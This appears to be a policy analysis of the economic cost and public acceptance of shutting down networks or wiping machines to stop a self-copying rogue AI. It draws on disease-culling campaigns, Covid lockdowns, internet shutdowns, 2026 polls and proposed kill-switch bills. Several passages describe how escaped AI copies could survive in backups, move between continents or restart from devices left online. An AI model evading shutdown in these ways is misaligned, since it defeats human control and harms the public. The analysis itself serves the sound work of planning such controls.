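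After hackers broke in at the end of August 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own computers to contain them. Its factories stopped and did not begin to restart until October 8, more than five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that measures the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Jaguar Land Rover was expected to bear more than half of this cost, and suppliers and local businesses most of the rest. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company so that it could pay suppliers.

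Neither case gives the exact cost of a shutdown. The Jaguar Land Rover figure includes harm from the attack itself, and nobody knows how much more damage the hackers would have done if the company had kept its systems on. Electricity, telephones and most of the internet worked normally during both. A network or power shutdown would make it harder for firms to repair their computers, so the same number of failed machines would probably cost more.

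### An hour, a day and a month

Some costs grow roughly in proportion to the length of a shutdown. An office that can't use its software loses about twice as much in two days as in one, and Jaguar Land Rover lost roughly 1,000 cars for each working day its factories were shut. Factories can make up part of the loss later with overtime, but hotels can't recover the income from rooms that went empty.

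Other harm starts almost at once. A hospital that loses its records or scanners may have to divert ambulances within minutes, and restoring the system the next day doesn't help those patients. Researchers found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, about a third, during the CrowdStrike outage. Card payments also stop immediately. When the Canadian network Rogers failed in July 2022, debit payments stopped across the country for most of a day and some emergency calls didn't go through. People with cash could cope with a day without card payments, but people who live from one payment to the next might go without food or medicine.

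Water usually lasts a little longer, because towers hold enough for some hours after the pumps lose power. But when pressure falls, contaminated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Residents then have to boil their water until tests show it is safe, which may be days after the power returns. During the Texas power cuts of February 2021, more than 14 million people had to boil their water, partly because pipes had frozen.

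As an invented example, suppose shutting down a region's networks costs $20 billion at once, through missed care, failed payments and machines that need repair, plus $10 billion for each day it lasts. An hour would cost about $20.4 billion, a day $30 billion and a week $90 billion. Unlike stock market operators who end a trading halt early, officials who reversed the order after an hour because the warning was false would still face the large initial cost. Backups that prevented half of the immediate harm would save $10 billion even in the shortest shutdown.

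Seven separate one-day shutdowns would cost $210 billion, more than twice as much as one lasting a week. This supports Gruetzemacher's advice not to lift measures while copies of the AI survive, since a second shutdown would incur the immediate cost again. After several weeks, however, the daily cost would rise as stocks of fuel and medicines ran out and small suppliers went bankrupt. Keeping a shutdown in place until nobody could find another copy might then cost more than several short ones.

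## Destroying healthy animals and trees in past eradication campaigns

Officials fighting an animal or plant disease destroy healthy animals or trees on purpose, because they can't find out in time which ones are infected. When they close a data centre, by contrast, the harm to other tenants is a side effect. A healthy host is an animal, tree or machine that officials destroy or cut off as a precaution, without knowing it to be infected.

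Past campaigns to eradicate animal and plant diseases are useful for predicting how people might react to similar orders against a rogue AI population, since the diseases also copied themselves and the owners of the destroyed animals and trees had usually done nothing wrong. They are less useful for predicting whether the orders would work, because diseases spread mostly to nearby hosts and don't plan.

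### Why the ring is wider than the visible disease

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and makes it drop early. An infected tree shows no symptoms for about 110 days on average, but can infect other trees during the last 100 of those days. If inspectors visit every 90 days and crews need another 60 to fell a tree, a typical tree has been infectious for about 200 days when it comes down. Felling only trees with symptoms would leave many hidden infections, so authorities use ring culling, which means clearing everything within a set distance of each case.

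Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015), in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, simulated an outbreak among 2,000 garden trees on four square kilometres, two of them infected at the start. When crews felled only a small ring of trees around each detected infection, they missed hidden infections and the disease spread widely, but a large ring destroyed healthy trees unnecessarily. A radius of 159 metres gave the lowest typical loss, 132 trees to disease and felling combined. A radius of 194 metres raised the typical loss to 149 but reduced the loss in a one-in-twenty bad case from 309 to 271. The researchers favoured erring on the wide side because a ring slightly narrower than the best one could fail badly.

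A ring of 63 metres made the outbreak last longest, typically almost nine years, because crews removed enough trees to slow the disease but not enough to end it.

In the model, delays in felling did more damage than missed infections. Inspectors could miss many infected trees because finding one was enough to have its neighbours felled too, but a longer notice period delayed every felling. The size of the outbreak at the start mattered even more. If 2.5 per cent of the trees, scattered at random, were infected when control began, about 80 per cent of all trees had to be felled even under the best strategy, which supports the case for acting early.

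The method also depends on the disease spreading mainly to neighbours. When Cunniffe and colleagues modelled a disease that could jump long distances, even a moderate infection rate made every culling radius unreliable. Rogue AI copies would probably spread more like this, because a copy can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next rack.

### Britain's neighbouring farms, 2001

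On February 19, 2001, inspectors suspected foot-and-mouth, a viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, at an Essex abattoir. By the time tests confirmed it the next day, at least 57 farms were infected, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The government's plans assumed no more than 10 infected farms at once. Sheep, which show few signs of the disease, had spread it around the country through livestock markets.

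The government aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report. From March 27 it also ordered that susceptible animals on farms bordering an infected one be killed within 48 hours. A separate cull covered sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland.

By the end of September, the campaign had killed more than 4 million animals to control the disease. Farmers and officials killed over 2 million more for welfare reasons, largely because movement bans had left animals without food or space. Only 2,026 farms had confirmed infections, but the government killed the livestock on about 8,570 others as a precaution. Of these, 3,329 were neighbouring farms, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament.

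The dispute centred on how many of those neighbours had the virus. *Wrong, but Useful* quotes David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, justifying the policy by saying that 17 per cent of neighbouring farms did. Data from Cumbria for May to September suggest about 5 per cent, although the epidemic was past its peak by then. If 17 per cent were infected, about 2,800 of the 3,329 farms lost healthy animals, and if 5 per cent were, about 3,200 did. Veterinary critics writing in Vet Times accepted the 24-hour rule, which had worked in earlier outbreaks. They were "vehemently opposed" to the 48-hour rule because the model behind it ignored large differences between species in how much virus they give off.

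The neighbour cull may nevertheless have saved farms. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, reran the epidemic in a simulation. Without the neighbour cull, about 13,100 farms lost their animals, compared with 10,598 in reality. Killing animals on every neighbouring farm reduced the number to about 9,200. The cull could help even when a farm was free of the virus, because an emptied farm can't catch the disease and pass it on. Officials had tended to choose small sheep farms at low risk, and based on the simulation, this appears to have led to another 1,000 to 2,000 farms losing their animals.

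In a simulation by Tildesley and colleagues, culling animals on neighbouring farms reduced losses where farms were dense. In an outbreak starting in Cumbria, 9,207 farms lost animals without the neighbour cull and 6,018 with it. In Surrey, where farms are sparse, the cull raised the number from 30 to 32. The researchers conclude that killing too few animals is a far greater risk than killing too many.

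There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. The model took its transmission rates from the 2001 epidemic, so it isn't an independent test, and new cases peaked at about the time the neighbour cull began. Critics therefore give much of the credit to the movement ban and faster killing on infected farms. The model also counted only farms. Tourism and its suppliers lost £4.5 to £5.4 billion after councils closed footpaths and television showed burning carcasses, while farming and the food trade lost £0.6 billion. Farmers received nearly £1.4 billion in compensation and other payments, but most businesses that lost visitors had no animals to be compensated for.

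Public feeling turned in April, when newspapers published pictures of Phoenix, a white calf who had survived the killing of her herd in Devon. From April 26 the government let officials exempt some cattle and rare breeds. It had also drawn up plans to vaccinate cattle in the worst-affected areas, but farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers did not give the plans enough support, partly because vaccination would have delayed the return of exports.

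### Florida's 1,900-foot rule

Florida declared an earlier citrus canker outbreak eradicated in 1994, after felling every citrus tree within 125 feet of a sick one and finding no new cases for two years. The National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) reports that bacteria found in the same part of the state a few years later were genetically identical to a 1980s strain, so the disease had probably survived undetected. An authority that had to verify the removal of every copy of a rogue AI, as Gruetzemacher recommends, could also declare success while some copies survived.

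Canker had also turned up in gardens near Miami's airport in 1995, and the 125-foot ring wasn't stopping it. Researchers mapped 18,769 garden trees in Miami to find out why. Their study, *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002), found that the furthest spread in a period varied from 12 metres to almost 3.5 kilometres. The state widened the ring to 1,900 feet (579 metres), a distance meant to catch 95 to 99 per cent of exposed trees and infected trees that didn't yet show symptoms. This increased the area around each sick tree from about one acre to about 260, so one sick tree could mean destroying the citrus in several hundred gardens.

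Some homeowners refused to let the crews in, and many sued. A judge stopped the felling of exposed trees in 1998, and between 2000 and 2004 injunctions protected healthy garden trees for two periods of about 18 months each. The legislature wrote the 1,900-foot distance into law in 2002. In February 2004 the Florida Supreme Court upheld the law, and that May the governor approved Florida Senate's *SB 2484* (2004), which provided for search warrants and made obstructing them a crime.

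Then four storms crossed Florida in August and September. The campaign had removed about 15,900 acres of infected and exposed groves before the storms, and officials ordered the destruction of three times that area afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Crews were removing 120,000 trees a week, but 32,000 of the 80,000 affected acres were still standing when Hurricane Wilma struck in October 2005.

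Gottwald and Irey (2007), in *Post-hurricane analysis of citrus canker II*, estimated that applying the rule after Wilma would destroy about a quarter of Florida's remaining commercial citrus. Even a 100-foot ring would have destroyed about 6 per cent, and growers feared that a narrower ring would only prolong the campaign. The US Department of Agriculture gave up on eradication in January 2006, and the state legislature repealed the rule in May. The campaign had destroyed about 12.7 million trees, including about 860,000 in private gardens, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

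Supporters of the programme blame the lawsuits for its failure. Infected sources of the bacteria did remain during the court battles, and the National Research Council says the disease reached new areas during the 1998 halt. The Department of Agriculture blames the hurricanes, which left about 75 per cent of commercial groves within five miles of a known infection. According to a press report from the time, *1,900-feet canker rule under review by state*, officials had been close to eliminating the disease before the storms.

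Both explanations are probably partly right. A hurricane can spread only the bacteria already present, and there would have been fewer without the injunctions. But the programme was short of staff and money before the first halt, and the backlog from which Wilma spread the bacteria in 2005 built up after the state had won in court. Nobody can say whether crews working without interruption would have finished before August 2004, but the delays do seem to have made the campaign more vulnerable to bad luck.

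### Olive trees in Apulia

Insects carry the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* between plants, and it can stop water from rising through a tree. In October 2013 Italy announced that it had found the bacterium in olive groves in Apulia, in the south of the country. An infected olive tree may look healthy for a year or more. In spring 2015 the European Union ordered Italy to fell infected trees and, in some zones, every susceptible plant within 100 metres of them, healthy or not. Italy planned to fell about 3,000 trees to create a buffer.

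Growers and environmental groups went to court, and in May 2015 an administrative court in Rome suspended the felling of the trees at issue. Putinja describes in *Italian Court Orders Halt to Destruction of Olive Trees in Puglia* how a court stopped the felling in October after 21 growers demanded proof that their trees had the disease. On December 18, prosecutors in Lecce halted all containment measures. They also investigated nine scientists and the official in charge of the emergency on suspicion of offences that included spreading the disease.

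The prosecutors' reasoning, according to Fox News, was that some withered trees showed no sign of the bacterium while some green ones had it. Authorities clear a ring around infected trees because healthy-looking trees can carry the infection. The withered trees with no sign of the bacterium are better evidence for the prosecutors, since they suggest something else was also killing olives, though a test can miss bacteria that are unevenly spread through a tree.

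The EU's highest court upheld the 100-metre rule in June 2016. In July the prosecutors released 2,223 trees, saying the emergency was over and the trees were no longer at risk, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2016). That same month the European Commission began proceedings against Italy over its delays. The criminal case later ended without a trial, although Granitto, in *Charges Dropped Against Scientists in Lecce Xylella Case*, reports that the scientists and officials were still blamed for omissions and mismanagement.

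Estimates of the number of infected trees have since reached about 21 million. The halt left infected trees standing for months while insects were active, which probably helped the disease spread at its northern edge. It can't explain the losses in the south, where a buffer of 3,000 trees could not have saved the more than 74,000 acres that Putinja reports the disease had already devastated by October 2015. The insects also travel on cars and lorries, so some might have crossed a completed buffer anyway. The EU has since halved the radius to 50 metres.

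### Denmark's mink

On November 4, 2020, Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers had to kill all of the country's mink, up to 17 million animals. The coronavirus had spread through mink farms, and a mutated version had infected 11 people. Frederiksen said the mutation might undermine the vaccines then in development. Danish law allowed the government to order killing on infected farms and in zones around them, but not elsewhere.

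The Danish government withdrew the order within days, but at least 10 million mink were already dead (Fortune, 2020). Food minister Mogens Jensen resigned on November 18. The legislation came into force more than a month after the cull started. In 2022, a parliamentary commission found that Prime Minister Frederiksen's announcement had been "grossly misleading" but that she had not knowingly broken the law (Bloomberg, *Danish Premier ‘Grossly Misled’ the Public on Mink Culling, Probe Finds*, 2022). The commission believed that Jensen had learned of the problem on November 5, earlier than he told a hearing (CPH Post, 2022). Frederiksen apologised to the breeders but defended the cull.

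The mink cull succeeded because it was fast, and most farmers obeyed before anyone had established whether they had to. The speed also made the error impossible to repair. The health authorities said on November 19 that the worrying variant had most likely died out, with no human case since September. Defenders of the cull can answer that a new variant might have emerged from the remaining farms. The government banned mink farming until the end of 2022. Nature World News (2022) reports that only 15 farmers took the compensation package that would have let them start again, and that compensation was expected to cost £1.8 to £2.2 billion.

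### Ostriches and cattle in 2025

Canada's food inspection agency ordered Universal Ostrich Farms in British Columbia to kill its flock of about 400 birds after tests found avian flu there on December 31, 2024. Sixty-nine birds had died by mid-January, and then the deaths stopped. The owners argued that the survivors had recovered and that their immunity was worth studying. The agency replied that apparently healthy birds could still carry the virus and let it mutate. It offered compensation of up to $3,000 a bird.

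Supporters camped at the farm, and US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. asked Canada to spare the flock. Two courts ruled for the agency. On November 6, 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case, and marksmen began shooting the roughly 300 remaining birds that night. The ten-month delay did not lead to any publicly known outbreak from the farm. That is some evidence that the danger was small, but one flock can't show how often waiting would be safe.

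In France the dispute was about lumpy skin disease, an insect-borne cattle virus that doesn't infect people. After the first case in June 2025, the state killed every animal in a herd if one had the disease, and vaccinated cattle in the surrounding area. By mid-December it had killed roughly 3,000 cattle. Protests spread that month after police used tear gas to clear the way to a farm in Ariège, where vets killed more than 200 cows. Two farming unions wanted to kill only sick animals and vaccinate more widely, while the largest union supported the government. Officials kept the whole-herd rule because, they argued, infected cattle could look healthy for weeks. They did extend vaccination to about 750,000 animals in the south-west.

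### What shaped consent

These six cases are famous because people fought over them, so they make resistance look more common than it is. American poultry farms have killed well over 150 million birds since 2022 to control avian flu, mostly without resistance. The federal government pays only for birds still alive when officials order the cull, which gives farmers a reason to report the disease quickly.

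In Florida, support for the citrus canker campaign depended less on the size of the payments than on who stood to gain. Growers got $26 a tree and homeowners $55, and the campaign took nearly nine times as many trees from commercial groves as from gardens. Yet growers backed the 1,900-foot rule for years, because canker threatened their trade with citrus states that were free of it. Homeowners gained almost nothing from eradication. After Hurricane Wilma, growers too concluded that the programme threatened them more than the disease did.

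Disputes over payment also continued after the programme ended. *State Loses Major Canker-Sore Takings Case* (Herbold and Eckley) describes an appeals court ruling that felling healthy trees was a taking of private property, for which the state owed money. But in 2012 a court reversed an order to pay $19.2 million to about 40,000 homeowners (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The award would have averaged about $480 each.

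People accept the loss of a visibly sick animal or tree much more easily than the loss of one that looks healthy. In the Miami Herald's *Too little, too late for treeless citrus lovers*, Miguel Melgar, who lost four trees, said the state should remove diseased trees "one by one" and leave the others. The ostrich farmers and the French unions made a similar argument. Officials therefore have to explain hidden infection to people who have reason to doubt them. The National Research Council lists poor public outreach among the causes of Florida's failure. In Apulia even the scientists disagreed, and Italy's national academy, the Accademia dei Lincei (2017), said it could not understand the rift between researchers in Bari and Lecce.

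Affection made the losses harder to accept and to price. A named calf changed the public mood in Britain, and many of the Apulian olives were centuries old. In France, an available vaccine also made the losses harder to accept, because it let farmers say that the killing was unnecessary. A vaccine existed in Britain too, but farming and food businesses helped keep it out of use.

A clear legal basis ended the injunctions in Florida but didn't make homeowners like the rule. The state would have gained more by settling the legal question before 1995. In Denmark, the lack of a legal basis had little effect on whether farmers complied that week, but it led to a minister's resignation and years of inquiry.

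### Wiping machines not known to be compromised

The closest equivalent for a rogue AI population is to erase and reinstall every machine that might hold a copy. Choosing machines by their distance from a captured one would make little sense, so investigators would look for machines that share a login, a software flaw or a supplier with it, much as British vets traced farms that had had contact with infected animals. *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* calls fixed-distance removal "rather unsophisticated" even for plants.

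An owner with a recent backup can recover from a mistaken wipe in hours, while a felled olive tree takes decades to replace. This should make owners more willing to consent and courts more willing to let officials act first and hear objections later. If Denmark's order had concerned servers, the government could have restored most of them when it found that the order was unlawful.

But a single machine may serve far more people than a farm does. Suppose investigators find 100 captured servers and wipe all 2,000 that share a login system with them. If each serves 5,000 people and takes four hours to restore, users lose 38 million person-hours of service from the 1,900 clean servers alone. Wiping 2,000 home computers would affect a few thousand people, but many would have no backup and would permanently lose photographs or unfinished work.

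Wiping a clean machine also gives less protection than emptying a healthy farm, because an emptied farm can't catch the disease, while a reinstalled server with the same flaw can be captured the same day. Repairing the flaw at the same time would give lasting protection, much like vaccination, and where a repair exists, it might make wiping clean machines unnecessary.

In Britain's 1967–68 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the virus reappeared when farmers restocked previously infected farms, which prolonged the epidemic. Restoring a computer from a backup could similarly bring back a rogue AI, because a backup made after the AI got in might contain a copy of it. Owners would have to use an older backup and lose their recent work, or keep the machine offline while someone checked the newer one.

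## How much disruption publics and governments have accepted

People can support a drastic measure in a poll, comply when it takes effect, and still turn against it if it lasts. A shopkeeper might tell a pollster that AI needs an off switch, wait patiently when a shutdown disables her card reader, and join a protest in the second week. Research on AI covers almost only poll responses. The best evidence on whether people comply and for how long comes from the Covid-19 pandemic and internet shutdowns.

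### What people told pollsters in 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. The margin of error was 2.2 points, according to the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's main finding, that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. People in the largest group might have meant very different things by "moderate", anywhere from a 5 per cent chance to a 40 per cent chance.

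The poll also asked about pausing the development of more advanced models. Americans favoured a pause by 48 to 31 per cent, and support in the six countries ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. But the option to pause described AI as already good enough, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Someone happy with today's chatbots and unafraid of them could have chosen it.

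Quinnipiac University published a poll of 1,202 people on September 30, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what US companies should do, 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

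In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. Someone in the larger group might support strict rules for AI companies but see little reason to shut down a network to stop an agent.

People can also fear AI without treating it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters between May 29 and June 3, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as important. The poll preceded the Hugging Face breach and the executives' warnings in September. By late September, 71 per cent of Americans preferred candidates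 who support stricter limits on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show how much opinion changed.

People outside rich Western countries may be less worried about AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Governments would have to persuade people in those countries too, since copies of a rogue AI could move to any country that left its networks open.

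### Prices that the polls left out

The AI Policy Institute asked the most direct question about stopping an AI in a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, conducted through online panels on June 10 and 11. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not specify how the switch would work, who would use it or what else it would turn off. A respondent could have pictured a button at OpenAI that would affect hardly anyone outside the company, or a power cut across northern Virginia.

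Some questions did mention a price, but none of the prices resembled those of a shutdown.

| Poll | Measure | Price in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed off switch | None | 86 per cent agree, 6 disagree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower AI development | 86 per cent support, 9 oppose |
| Politico, United States | A pause on more advanced models | Significant benefits forgone | 48 per cent pause, 31 continue |
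| Politico, Britain and Canada | A safer approach to AI | The country falls behind in AI | 53 per cent accept |

Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that Americans who voted for Donald Trump were less willing to fall behind other countries in AI. Nearly half thought the United States should keep up even if that meant taking risks.

Slower progress and a lost technological lead would harm companies and countries, but most respondents would hardly notice the effects for years. Magyar Nemzet also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who argues that fear of AI is outpacing experience with it. About a third of the respondents had never or only very rarely used AI software in daily life, so they would feel little effect from a pause, but a network shutdown would affect them as much as anyone else.

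The pollsters didn't ask people whether they would go a week without their bank account, phone connection or wages to stop a rogue AI. Nobody knows how quickly support would fall as the shutdown grew longer, or whether people would accept a second one after the first turned out to be a false alarm.

The AI Policy Institute's own results suggest that support for a ban could fall sharply when voters are offered a narrower option. Asked to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no rules on its AI, 57 per cent of voters preferred the ban, but 38 per cent did when the data centre would have safety rules. Voters also preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21 per cent. A government that asked people to choose between a shutdown and doing nothing might win their support, then lose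 it as soon as critics described a narrower option.

A pollster could measure this by splitting 1,200 respondents among four versions of one question, one with no mention of disruption and the others with an hour, a day or a week without internet. Each group would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to detect a drop of 19 points, like the one for data centres.

### Trading restrictions against deaths

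Researchers used a similar method during the pandemic, and it works better than asking people whether they support a policy. In *Diabolical Dilemmas of COVID-19* (2020), Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter asked Dutch adults to choose repeatedly between ways of relaxing the lockdown. They described the options only by their effects, such as deaths, lost income and children falling behind at school. They calculated from these choices that the average respondent would accept a lasting income loss of more than 15 per cent for 77 households to avoid one death.

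That rate gives a rough idea of how many deaths a shutdown to stop a rogue AI might have to prevent for people to accept it. If the shutdown bankrupted enough small firms to impose this kind of loss on 770,000 households, it would have to prevent 10,000 deaths at the Dutch rate. If officials thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the warning was real and the shutdown would work, the rogue AI would have to threaten a million deaths. However, the Dutch respondents were choosing during a pandemic that was already killing people, and they may care less about deaths that are only forecast.

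An average also hides how much people differ. Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson (2020) put similar choices to nearly 6,000 Americans in *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact* and sorted them into four groups. About 36 per cent cared mostly about limiting infections, and 13 per cent wanted to reopen almost regardless of the risk. The other two groups fell in between and weighed delay and economic recovery differently. In an emergency, a group of 13 per cent could cause much more trouble for a measure that needs everyone's cooperation than for one that works with partial compliance.

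### What happened when restrictions arrived

Within a day of the announcement of Britain's first lockdown in March 2020, 93 per cent of Britons polled by YouGov supported it. Few policies get that much support, but it didn't guarantee that people would follow every rule for a year.

The largest study of how behaviour changed is *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021). It analysed more than 200,000 survey responses collected in 14 countries between March and December 2020. People wore masks more as the year went on but kept their distance from others less. The researchers argue that wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while staying away from friends is a large sacrifice that gets harder the longer it lasts. People reported their own behaviour, so they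 may have exaggerated how well they followed the rules.

If the same is true of measures against rogue AI, people would get used to identity checks for renting servers but would find it harder each week to stay offline. Partial compliance would also achieve less against AI copies than it did against the virus. Distancing helped even when many people cheated, because each avoided contact reduced infections. But if officials asked the owners of 10 million captured devices to disconnect them and 95 per cent did so, the 500,000 still online would be more than enough for the AI to start again.

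Fear of infection kept more people at home in 2020 than legal restrictions did. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) uses phone-location records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring American counties with different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. An AI agent running on rented servers gives people no visible danger to react to, and avoiding shops or websites wouldn't protect them from it. The government would therefore have to enforce most of a shutdown, and people would probably blame it for most of the cost.

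### Nepal and Russia

Nepal's government fell within days of blocking social media. On September 4, 2025, it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because their owners had not registered with the state. Millions of Nepalis use these services to talk to relatives working abroad, whose remittances equal about a quarter of the country's economic output. On September 8, police fired on young protesters and killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds burned government buildings. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

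Nepal's ban triggered the protests, but many protesters were angrier about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children, and the shootings did more than the ban to bring down the government. Missing paperwork was also a very weak justification for a block. A democratic government fighting a rogue AI, with public evidence of damage, would have a much stronger one. Still, Nepal's experience shows that people who already distrust their rulers can turn against a restriction within days, and that lifting it quickly may not calm them.

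Russians have put up with far more disruption from cuts to mobile internet, which the authorities have imposed since May 2025 to hinder drone attacks. That November, officials in the Ulyanovsk region said restrictions there would last until the end of the war. Drivers could not use online maps and some shops could not take card payments, but there were no mass protests.

One reason for the lack of protest in Russia is that the internet cuts were only partial. Home broadband generally kept working, and from September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of approved services, including government portals, the search company Yandex and online marketplaces, that would stay available on mobile phones during shutdowns. Another reason is fear, since Russian police arrest people for small protests. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence of what Russians would accept if they could object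 safely.

An approved list would also reduce the harm of a shutdown aimed at a rogue AI, because hospitals, banks and emergency services could stay online. But an agent that broke into one approved service could use it to reach the others, so each addition to the list would make the shutdown less effective. Whoever wrote the list would decide which businesses could trade. The Russian list favours services that the state can monitor, which gives democracies good reason to settle their own lists in advance and in public.

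### Duration, shared burdens and trust

People can lose patience with drastic measures even in a state that punishes protest. China kept its strict Covid rules, including lockdowns of whole cities, for almost three years. On November 24, 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed 10 people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped the residents, which officials denied. Protests spread to several cities, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the rules. The virus was already spreading and the economy was struggling, so the protests were probably not the only reason. Still, under Gruetzemacher's rule for lifting measures, people would also have to wait without knowing when the measures would end.

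People also want those in charge to obey the same rules. In May 2020, British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles to his parents' property during lockdown while he was ill. In *The Cummings effect*, Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England, though not in the same way in Scotland and Wales. In a rogue AI emergency, the obvious source of resentment would be an AI company that stayed online while its escaped agents kept everyone else offline. Cutting off the company first would reduce that resentment, even if it did little to stop the agents.

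Trust in officials also affected behaviour from the start. *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) compared European regions when their governments announced lockdowns. People cut their non-essential trips more in regions with more trust in politicians. Other differences between the regions, such as how many people could work from home, could also explain this, but it is the result one would expect.

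Americans trust few of the people who might order drastic measures against AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. But about 8 in 10, including majorities of both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A president who ordered a shutdown would therefore start without much trust, and even people who agreed with the goal might suspect the motive.

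### What governments have been willing to do

In April 2020 about half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home. The world's output shrank by about 3 per cent that year, or roughly $2.5 trillion, although the virus itself and people's own caution caused some of that loss. The total was nearly three times the $900 billion that halting a tenth of the world economy for a month would cost. So governments will accept enormous disruption when they are frightened enough, but they have so far hesitated over much cheaper measures on AI.

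Members of the US Congress proposed several such measures after the Hugging Face breach. The table draws on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

| Bill | Who could order a stop | Status in September 2026 |
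|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, House) | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Introduced July 23, awaiting action |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Senate) | The company that developed the model | Fast track blocked September 16 |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | Commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, awaiting action |
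| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler, House) | Nobody; a federal standards agency would write guidelines on finding and controlling agents | Announced September 9, not yet introduced |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to report incidents to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The House had only one working week left in mid-September before its recess, which would last until after the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on any of the main AI bills either.

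Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual steps but that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected. The bill could still go through the normal process, and his objection is little evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted.

Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could harm bystanders by reaching search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The worry may be exaggerated because Kennedy's bill covers advanced models, but many ordinary products run on those models. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

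The White House has been more hostile than Congress. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. He was responding to calls for a slowdown, not to proposals for a mandatory off switch. In the Politico poll, more of his own voters favoured a pause (44 per cent) than wanted to continue (40 per cent). Still, Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he is unlikely to order an expensive shutdown on a 1 per cent warning.

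Not all political leaders share the administration's view. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported the calls for caution in her annual speech that month and invited the leading laboratories to talks. But the EU had spent much of the previous year preparing large investments in computing power to catch up with the United States and China.

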